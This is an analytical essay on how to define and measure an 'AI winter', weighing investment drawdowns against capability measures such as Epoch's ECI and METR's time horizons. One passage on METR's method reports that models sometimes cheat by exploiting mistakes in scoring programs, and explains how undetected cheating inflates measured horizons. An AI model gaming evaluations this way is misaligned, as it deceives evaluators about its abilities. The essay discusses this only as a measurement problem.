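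Leaving the decision to the press is less objective than it looks. One trader in the press-based market was nervous about betting against a burst, because a brief scare could satisfy the wording if a few newspapers called it the end of the bubble. He gave the market's reaction to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as an example. The creator replied that the share-price or funding condition must also be met.

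The wording is ambiguous. In The Standard, an analyst says that "the bubble already deflated", but those are his words, not the newspaper's, and it isn't obvious that "deflated" means "burst". The article came from the news agency AFP, and the rule doesn't specify whether three newspapers that print the same agency story count as three outlets or one. The numerical half of the rule is clearer. A three-month count that began on 29 October could not be complete before the end of January 2027.

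*Long list of AI questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would examine the evidence and publish its best estimate of quantities that no agency reports, such as the Chinese government's spending on training AI models. A council would also suit questions about AI spending in general, since someone has to decide which data centres are for AI. It would have to last until the question is resolved, and its members should have no stake in the answer, which excludes many people who work in AI.

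### Plateaus and deliberate pauses

One reader of Grunewald's essay thought an "AI autumn" was more likely than a winter. In an autumn, investment would continue steadily and many people would use AI for what it does well, but advances would become much rarer, some problems would turn out to be intractable and excitement would fade. Grunewald agreed that this was a real possibility. His rule would not count this scenario as a winter, though a rule based on stalled progress would.

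An autumn might delay transformative AI by longer than a brief crash would. That matters to people who are waiting for transformative AI, even if people who fear for their funding could get through an autumn comfortably.

A deliberate pause raises a similar problem. If governments or companies stop training larger models, progress may slow while spending stays high, because the companies still have customers to serve. This slowdown becomes a winter only if investors and researchers then leave. Counting every successful pause as a winter would group a safety policy with a market collapse, though the two have very different consequences.

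### Three invented paths

The differences are easiest to see with invented figures. Each path below starts in year 0 with yearly spending on AI at 100 and the best system scoring 60% on a hard test. The best score had risen by six points a year for several years before that.

| Path | Measure | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall, quick recovery | Spending | 100 | 45 | 95 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
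| | Best score (%) | 60 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 80 | 86 |
| Long plateau | Spending | 100 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 100 |
| | Best score (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Funding falls, progress continues | Spending | 100 | 80 | 60 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| | Best score (%) | 60 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 90 |

In the sharp fall, AI shares lose 40% in two weeks, stay more than 30% below their peak for eight months and recover by the end of year 2. In the plateau, they slide slowly to 25% below their peak and stay there. On the third path, they fall steadily by 60% over two years and do not recover. In all three scenarios, newspapers report that a bubble has burst whenever shares have been down by 30% for three months. The scenarios ignore the deadlines of the various questions.

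| Rule | Sharp fall, quick recovery | Long plateau | Funding falls, progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment down 50% | Yes, in year 1 | No | Yes, in year 3 |
| People commonly call it a winter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Press wording, plus shares down 30% for three months | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shares down 30% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shares down 35% within ten trading days | Yes | No | No |
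| "Sustained" 20% fall in shares during three months | Yes | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
| Best score improves by less than 2% in four years | No | Yes | No |
| Capabilities flat for 12 months, on purpose | No | Only if someone intended it | No |

The sharp fall satisfies every rule about money or share prices, although spending is well above its old peak by year 3 and the best systems lose less than a year of progress. A history of AI would probably give it no more than a paragraph. The result under the 50% rule is the same for the third path, even though spending there is still 60% down at the end. On the plateau, the best score rises by one point instead of thirty over five years. Only the rules about progress could detect this, apart from one ambiguous rule about share prices.

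That ambiguity comes from the word "sustained". If shares must stay at least 20% below their peak for three straight months, the plateau and the third path both qualify. If they must lose 20% within three months, neither does, since even on the third path they lose only about 11% a quarter. The LessWrong question can't be answered from figures.

### A two-part rule

No single yes or no can separate these paths, because funding and progress move differently in each. It is better to record them separately:

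- **Funding collapse:** worldwide yearly spending on AI, after inflation, is at least 50% below its highest earlier level for two calendar years in a row.
- **Progress slowdown:** for two years in a row, the best AI systems improve at less than half their average rate over the three years before the slowdown began, on a measure that people have fixed in advance.

On the invented figures, the sharp fall is neither a funding collapse nor a progress slowdown, because in year 2 spending is back to 95 and the best score is again rising by six points. The plateau is only a progress slowdown, and the third path is only a funding collapse. People who think a winter is essentially a loss of money can use only the funding part, while those who think progress must slow as well can require both parts to hold in the same years. The two groups could then disagree about what "AI winter" means and still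 make forecasts that others can compare and score.

Since the question is whether a winter comes before TAI, the rule also needs a start date for the winter. On the third path, spending begins to fall in year 1, passes the 50% mark in year 3 and meets the two-year condition in year 4. Year 3 seems the best compromise. The first small decline could be noise, and using year 4 could count TAI as coming first only because the collapse took time to confirm.

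The two-year condition makes the rule slow. If spending collapsed in 2027, no one could confirm a winter until the 2028 figures came in, probably in 2029. A council could report a provisional result after the first bad year and say that it might be reversed.

The 50% threshold is as arbitrary here as it was in Grunewald's essay. Keeping it allows comparison with existing forecasts, but excludes a 45% fall lasting six years, which would do more damage than a 50% fall lasting two. Whoever resolves the question should publish the size and length of the drawdown as well as the answer, so that readers who prefer another threshold can apply it. Spending in dollars can also mislead if chips become much cheaper, because the same training compute would then cost less. Total spending is also difficult to measure, starting with deciding what counts as AI spending.

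The progress part is weaker. It depends on the chosen measure still containing harder questions several years later, and on companies releasing their best systems instead of keeping them for internal use. It also compares progress with the previous three years. If progress in those years was unusually fast, it could halve and still be quick by historical standards, and the rule would count a slowdown that few users noticed.

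Neither part of the rule measures interest in AI, which most definitions of a winter include. Interest could be a third entry, recorded in the same way, once someone finds a better series than counts of books, papers or jobs. For now, the rule could miss the well-funded "dark ages" that Schank feared.

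## Measuring a fall in investment

The funding half of the two-part rule requires a yearly figure for worldwide spending on AI, and nobody publishes one. Several data series each cover part of this spending. They sometimes give conflicting pictures of whether a year was good or bad, so a forecaster has to choose one before measuring how far it has fallen.

### The formula

The drawdown in year *t* is

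D(t) = 1 − I(t) / (highest I up to and including year t)

where I(t) is the investment in that year. In a record year the drawdown is zero. The best-known yearly figures come from the AI Index, a report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table shows the totals in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), in billions of dollars, with the drawdowns they imply:

| Year | Total corporate investment | Drawdown | Private investment only | Drawdown |
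|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 0% | 145.4 | 0% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 30% | 113.0 | 22% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 44% | 104.3 | 28% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 30% | 151.5 | 0% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 0% | 344.7 | 0% |

In 2024 private investment was at a record, while the total was still 30% below its peak despite having grown by 26% that year.

### What to count

Private investment here means venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. Quid, a data company, collects both figures. Capital expenditure and government research budgets are the other main candidates for I.

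| Series | Who publishes it | When | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Stanford HAI, from Quid's data | Yearly, in the following spring | State funds; what large companies spend on their own AI |
| Total corporate investment | Stanford HAI, from Quid's data | Yearly, in the following spring | The same, and much of the money goes to a company's former owners |
| Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | The companies | Quarterly, about a month after the quarter ends | Other companies; some leased data centres; salaries |
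| Government research money | Each government | Usually yearly, with its budget | No world total; differing definitions of AI; secret military work |

Counts of private investment leave out state funds, which are large in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government "guidance funds" put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid counts $131.8 billion of private investment in China from 2013 to 2025. A fall in private investment there might therefore mean only that the state had taken over the funding.

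Including acquisitions in total investment causes a different problem, because most of the purchase price goes to the start-up's shareholders. When a company buys an AI start-up for $10 billion, the start-up's researchers may have no more to spend than before. The total is therefore a better guide to how much investors and companies want a share of AI than to how much AI research they are funding.

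Capex figures appear soonest and come closest to measuring spending on training compute, but companies define capex differently. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which resemble buying equipment on credit, while Amazon's forecast is for cash spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of cloud companies' spending, put the four companies' total for the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion. The Financial Times put it at $207 billion, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Nearly all of the difference is in Amazon's figure, in which Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

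Both counts leave out a lot of building. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Its partners are paying the other $33 billion or so, which won't appear in Meta's capex. Google reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet started and other obligations. These commitments become capex only as equipment arrives, and some may never do so because they are for energy and rented capacity.

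Late deliveries can also lower capex even when no company has decided to spend less. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity. The four companies are also no longer the only very large spenders. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to the Financial Times figures. The 2027 amount is more than any of the four expected to spend in 2026.

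Companies' own reports are a safer source for capex than summaries of them. Stanford HAI says Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald calculates was 114% more than a year earlier. That implies about $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so Google would have had to average $42 billion in the other three quarters to reach $150 billion for the year.

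Government research money was central to the slump of the 1980s but is now a minor part of the total. Adjusted for inflation, the four companies now spend more in a day than the US government spent on AI research in all of 1988. If governments halved their research budgets, no worldwide figure would visibly change, though university researchers would certainly be affected.

### How far capex would have to fall

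Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, by the Financial Times's count. After their first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion for 2026. If they spend that much and then return to the 2025 level, the drawdown would be 1 − 410/725, or 43%. A 50% rule would require spending below $362.5 billion, so a return to 2025 spending, a record at the time, would not trigger it.

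By the end of October their forecasts for 2026 added up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, compared with at least $640 billion in January. The threshold is half the $730 billion midpoint, or $365 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024, so even if spending fell by half, it would still be well above the 2024 level.

The plans for 2027 make more difference. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry agrees to slow down. Bank of America's estimate is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), although it is for "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and may cover more than these four. Each row of the table takes one of these amounts as the peak:

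| Peak | 50% threshold | Drawdown if spending returns to $730bn | Drawdown if spending returns to $410bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $730bn in 2026 | $365bn | 0% | 44% |
| $1,000bn in 2027 | $500bn | 27% | 59% |
| $1,163bn in 2027 | $582bn | 37% | 65% |

If spending reaches $1 trillion, a return to the 2025 level of $410 billion would easily pass the threshold and count as part of a collapse, although a return to that level from a peak of $730 billion would not.

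The peak should include only money that companies have already spent. The four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September 2026, and the rest of the year's figure was still a forecast. If they abandoned their plans for 2027, the forecast of a trillion dollars would not affect the drawdown.

### The fall of 2014–15 and the fall of 2021–23

The first of these, the 49% fall that Grunewald reported, probably did not happen. In the current AI Index, corporate investment rose by 34% from 2014 to 2015, from $19.0 billion to $25.4 billion. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) supports the 2014 figure, reporting that investment grew more than thirteenfold from that year to reach $252.3 billion in 2024. Grunewald may have used an older version of the data. Stanford HAI said in 2022 that private investment had more than doubled in 2014, and an unusually high figure for that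 year could have made 2015 look like a sharp fall. Whatever the explanation, this case is no longer evidence that investment can nearly halve during a boom.

The fall after 2021 is better evidence of that. Total AI investment dropped by 44% in two years, and acquisitions alone by 53%. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of this decline. When Grunewald published his 50% rule the following spring, total investment was heading for a fall only six percentage points short of that threshold.

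Few people seem to have thought of the 2022 fall in AI investment as a winter. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) reported drops of 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China, and Stanford HAI used a very similar headline. Both noted that the longer trend was still upwards. Popular histories of AI have not added a third winter.

Stanford HAI has since revised its figures for these years considerably. It first put private AI investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) raised that to $125.4 billion and reported $91.9 billion for 2022, a fall of 26.7%. The 2026 edition raises the 2021 figure again, to $145.4 billion, and puts the fall at 22%. Comparing the figures first published for each year gives a fall of only 2%.

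The percentage change has varied less between editions than the dollar amounts have. In the 2023 edition, total investment fell by 31% in 2022, from $276.1 billion to $189.6 billion, as Quartz reported at the time. The latest edition has much larger amounts for both years but a fall of 30%. A forecasting question should therefore use the same edition for the peak and the later year, and specify that edition in advance.

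Whether 2023 was an AI winter under Grunewald's rule depends on which price index one uses to adjust for inflation. The AI Index figures are in the dollars of each year, and Our World in Data publishes a version adjusted for inflation. In real terms, total investment in 2023 was at least 50% below its 2021 peak if prices rose by 11.4% or more over those two years. US consumer prices rose by about 12%, which makes the fall slightly more than 50%, but the price index for the whole US economy rose by about 11%, which makes it slightly less.

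The fall would not have counted as a funding collapse under the two-part rule with either index, because the rule requires two years at half the peak and the real drawdown was roughly 35% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. This supports the two-year condition, since without it the year when companies were rushing to copy ChatGPT could have counted as a winter.

### Falls in other industries

The fall in AI investment after 2021 was much deeper than the 24% fall in solar that Grunewald cited, and close to the 48% fall he cited for crypto. Crypto investors called their slump a winter, borrowing the word from AI.

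During the British railway bubble of the 1840s, share prices fell before investment did. Railway shares lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, by the historian Andrew Odlyzko's figures, but spending on construction kept rising until 1847 because companies had already started building. Using share prices to date the fall in investment would have placed it two years too early, while tracking only construction spending would have missed the warning from share prices.

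Telecoms after 2000 is a closer match for today's data centres, since the money went into physical networks. American telecoms companies roughly halved their yearly capex between 2000 and 2003, by industry estimates, while internet use kept growing. This supports the readers who told Grunewald that the dot-com crash would have met his rule. The fall in telecoms spending would probably also meet the funding part of the stricter rule, if spending stayed near its low for a second year. The stricter rule would then correctly record a funding collapse without a slowdown in the technology.

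### The study of 914 AI companies

A Chinese study by the research outlet Dongcha Beating suggests that money usually moves within AI and seldom leaves it. Huxiu published the study as *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (roughly, "We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles", 2026). It sorts companies into 15 "narratives", or lines of AI that investors favoured at some point between 1956 and 2026, and adds up each line's funding by year in 2025 dollars.

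Individual areas of AI often lost most of their funding. Companies selling AI and automation software to businesses raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. By the same measure, funding fell by 75% for medical AI and 67% for computer vision. Across all areas, funding fell by more than half in 14 of the study's 84 year-on-year comparisons.

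Over the same period, the companies that build the most advanced general models raised much more money, from about $1.1 billion in 2022 to $18 billion in 2023 and $93.1 billion in 2025. The study concludes that investors move to another line of AI when one disappoints, and that money and people have left the field together only once, in the late 1980s. As evidence for that period, it cites attendance at the AAAI conference, which fell by 74%, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

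Self-driving cars had their own short winter. By the study's count, their funding fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then recovered to $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Grunewald, who had a few years' less data, used them as an example of funding that held up as interest faded.

The claim that total AI funding never halved for long has weaker support than the number of companies suggests, because it comes from Stanford's series for private investment and not from the 914 companies. That series begins in 2013 and leaves out acquisitions, the part that fell most after 2021. The study also adjusts its own figures for inflation but not Stanford's. Adjusting those too would make the fall in private investment from 2021 to 2023 about 36%, instead of the 28% it reports. The claim still holds after these corrections, but the total came much closer to halving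 than the study implies. The study has no comparable total for the years between the early 1990s and 2013.

The large falls in single lines depend on the study's own database, which has 1,742 funding rounds and valuations over several decades. The researchers used industry rankings, stock market listings and lists of failed companies to look for companies that had mattered in each boom. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private funding events in 2025 alone. With so few rounds in the study's database for each line and year, one missing deal could make an ordinary year look like a collapse.

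The method also exaggerates some falls by starting from the best year. When funding is erratic, the years after a record will usually be lower even if nothing fundamental has changed. Each company is also counted in only one category, so if a business software company started calling its product generative AI in 2023, its funding could appear to move from one category to another. These problems can't completely explain falls of 70% or 80%, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

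The finding may also be less reassuring now than it would have been in 2021. Investors could move money from one line of AI business to another because several were of similar size. In the study's data, companies building advanced models raised $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with $18.7 billion for self-driving and $15.4 billion for AI chips. If investors lost confidence in the model companies, the other lines could not absorb that much money.

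### Large deals

A few large deals can dominate a year's total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round made up about 12% of private AI investment in 2025, though private investment would still have doubled without OpenAI. The figures for 2026 will be harder to interpret. Early in the year, SpaceX bought xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, at a valuation of $250 billion. If Quid includes the deal at that price, it alone will exceed all corporate AI investment in 2023, although combining two of Musk's companies does little to fund new research. If there is no similar merger in 2027, the drop in the total could look like a slump.

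Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 brought in new money, $81.3 billion according to Huxiu. The investment series will record all of it in one year, although the company will presumably spend it over several. Capex is smoother in this respect because it is recorded as the money is spent.

Publishing the total with and without the ten largest deals would make such years easier to interpret. The number of newly funded companies is another useful check, but it can also mislead. Robotics 24/7, citing the 2022 AI Index, reported that this number fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 746 in 2021, while private investment more than doubled in 2021 alone. Investors were making fewer, larger deals, so the number of companies fell even though 2021 was a record year for funding at the time.

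### Double counting

Money passes between AI companies, so adding the series together can count it more than once. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, the laboratory pays that $10 billion to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. Investment and capex each rise by $10 billion, so their sum rises by $20 billion, although the cloud company has bought only $10 billion worth of chips.

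Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of new shares to help pay for its data centres, and the chip sellers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of them, according to *Meta Aktienanalyse* (2026). That interest isn't binding, and the purchases would cover only a small part of the sale. But links like this matter more in a downturn. If a supplier stopped investing in its customers, they might also buy less from it, and a total that combined its investment with their purchases would count the same loss twice.

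It is better to check capex against suppliers' revenue than to add the two together. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled to $115.8 billion in its latest results, while the four companies' capex rose by 83% in the third quarter. Both measures show that spending was still growing fast. If capex fell but Nvidia's revenue did not, other buyers, such as SpaceX or governments, would probably have taken the four companies' place.

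### Relabelling

A company can enter or leave the AI statistics by changing how it describes itself. Huxiu reports that AI companies received 35.3% of American venture capital in 2021 and 82.7% in 2026. Much of that increase is real, but some of it must come from companies that added AI to an existing product or to their pitch to investors. In a slump they would have reason to drop the label, as researchers did in the 1990s. Relabelling therefore exaggerates both the rise and the fall. To limit this, Quid could follow a fixed group of companies from the peak onwards, whatever they later called themselves.

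Capex is harder to relabel because a company reports all of it, but not all of it is for AI. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) describes the $207 billion that the four companies spent in the third quarter as "AI-related", but that figure is their entire capex. Amazon's share includes its warehouses, and by Fitzgerald's figures its cloud division accounted for only about 65% of the company's spending. If Amazon halved its spending on AI and kept its warehouse spending the same, its total capex would fall by much less than half.

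Capex is still the best single series for the funding half of the rule, because it is published promptly, tracks actual spending and is hard for one merger to distort. It should cover each year's largest spenders instead of the same four companies. Stanford's total is the best second series, because it includes the start-ups that capex leaves out. If only one series falls by half, a resolution council would do better to publish both drawdowns than to average them.

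## Measuring a slowdown in progress

The progress half of the two-part rule compares the current rate of improvement with the average of the previous three years. Confirming a slowdown takes two more years, so the rule needs a measure of capability that works for about five years. Scores on a single benchmark usually approach the maximum sooner, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead rates tasks by how long they take people.

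### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores, and C is the model's ECI. Two models can be years apart and share no tests, as long as other models link the benchmarks they took.

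The slope strongly affects how much a benchmark score changes as a model's ECI rises. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's ECI rose from 140 to 150, its expected score would rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models well for a short time, until they all score near the top.

The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then places every other model relative to those two. A rate of 15 points a year therefore means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI says that a change in the rate indicates faster or slower progress. That is enough for the two-part rule, which depends only on whether the rate has halved.

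In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while models without this feature have improved by about 6. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The latest record is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is higher than expected from the earlier trend, but is only one data point. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year.

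### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

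A model's time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks in minutes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

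*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

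The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. By that conversion, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months.

### How low the rate would have to fall

The best ECI score rose from 126 in November 2023 to 174 in November 2026, an average of 16 points a year. A slowdown that began now would mean gains of less than 8 points, half that average, in each of the next two years. The record would therefore still be below 182 in November 2027.

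Eight points a year is also about the rate Epoch found before April 2024, so AI progress could return to its pace in the years around ChatGPT's release and still meet the rule.

For METR's measure, halving the rate of progress means doubling the doubling time. If time horizons now double every four months, the threshold is eight months. The threshold depends heavily on the baseline: it is 262 days using METR's rate since 2023, but 178 days using its rate since 2024, and a doubling time of 178 days would still be faster than the average since 2019. Whoever resolves the question should therefore publish the new rate alongside the yes or no, as with the size of a drawdown.

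Both thresholds assume that steps of the same size always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works this way, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled are hard to support. For example, Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, in METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

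METR's estimates for the best models rose through that easy stretch between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes in early 2025. This may explain some of the rapid doubling since 2024. A halving would still be meaningful despite Lewis's objection, but the objection is a good reason to want to see one in both measures.

### The false alarm of 2023–24

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it scores 126.2 in the current edition of the ECI. No model beat that score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scores 126.5, on 29 February 2024, although the index includes more than 50 other models released between the two. In an earlier edition, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.9.

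Anyone applying a one-year rule in March 2024 would have declared a severe slowdown. But Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to April. By December, OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7, 16 points above Claude 3 Opus, which had come out less than ten months earlier.

The one-year rule fails here partly because the year starts on the day GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 was a big jump, so the year starts at a peak. Even a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released three months later scores only 113. If the year had started one day earlier, it would have included most of that jump and looked like a very good year for progress.

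The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% intervals are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 122.1 to 128.9 for Claude 3 Opus, so Claude 3 Opus could easily be a few points better than GPT-4, or slightly worse.

The two-year condition would have prevented the mistake, because the record rose by 16 points in the second year. But the three-year baseline would have been a problem, because Epoch has extended the index back only to December 2021 and warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

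A smaller pause occurred in 2025. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August, and the record had risen only to 150.3 by mid-November. The record had reached 162.5 by the following June.

### How long detection takes

Suppose that progress really does slow, from 15 ECI points a year to 5. The table shows how far the best score would fall behind the old trend:

| Months after the slowdown | Gain at 15 points a year | Gain at 5 points a year | Shortfall |
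|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 12 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 24 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Re-estimating scores is not a serious obstacle to measuring a slowdown. When Epoch changed its statistical method in autumn 2026, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, much less than a shortfall of 5 points after six months. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 in an earlier edition to 153.1.

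Irregular release dates are a bigger problem. After o1, 104 days passed before another model set a record, and a trend of 15 points a year rises by more than 4 points in that time. The record can therefore be 4 points below trend just before a release even if progress hasn't slowed. A new model's score is also uncertain by several points at first. For Claude Fable 5, Epoch's 90% interval extends about 3 points in each direction.

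Six months of data would be enough to reasonably suspect a fall from 15 to 5 points a year. After a year, the shortfall would be 10 points, more than a long gap between releases and the error on one score could together explain. A milder slowdown, from 15 to 7 points a year, would take 15 months to produce the same shortfall. The two-part rule would take two years to confirm either slowdown.

METR's time-horizon measure would not detect a slowdown any faster. If the doubling time rose from 4 months to 12, the longest time horizon after six months would be half what the old trend predicted. The uncertainty in the estimate for a single model is about that large. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

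The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons because some errors affect all models alike. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The author could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

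### What can break the measures

Near the top of a benchmark, small differences in score imply large differences in capability. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 49% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while going from 97% to 99% corresponds to more than 5, or about four months of progress at the current rate. A few errors in the answer key could hide that much improvement. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so it has to keep finding harder benchmarks. Otherwise, the best models might have very uncertain ECI scores or none at all.

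METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. It had too few long tasks at the time. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the others would take. The November update adds longer tasks, but timing people on work that lasts for weeks is slow and expensive, and the new tasks may also prove too short to measure later models.

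A model can sometimes get credit by cheating, for instance by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review the suspicious ones. The reviewers' decisions can change the measured time horizon several-fold. For example, a model might honestly complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If undetected cheating raised its success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 50%, and on the four-hour tasks by less, its 50% time horizon would rise from 4 hours to 16. Stricter reviewing of later models could therefore look like a slowdown in progress.

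**Changed tests.** In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and revised many of the old ones. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR considers the new set better, and the change is within its margin of error. But anyone who compared an old figure with a new one would have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the speed of progress. As with investment, the baseline and the later figures have to come from the same edition.

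**Unreleased models.** Companies finish some models months before releasing them, and may never release others. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the models behind the acceleration were unreleased. An earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still have claimed that the rate had barely changed.

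This evidence is hard to check, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR considered most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. The same gap could hide a slowdown, because a company with several finished models in reserve could keep setting public records for a while after its research had stalled.

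**Distance from real work.** Most of the tasks in both measures have answers that a program can check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from Epoch. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. This result describes the models' current level, and models that are far below a standard can still be improving quickly.

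In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the stronger claim that capability on real work is also growing more slowly. He relies largely on internal OpenAI data. He finds that the time horizon of the company's models on its own research tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

At a 50% success rate, the difference is less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Extending a curve like METR's through those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both horizons are far below METR's estimates for the best models, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months.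 The calculation is crude, and OpenAI is grading its own systems. Still, a series like this would be a useful third measure if OpenAI published it regularly, because the success rates are still far below 100%.

### Weaker indicators

People often cite other signs of a slowdown that are easier to observe. Most of them are really about money or interest.

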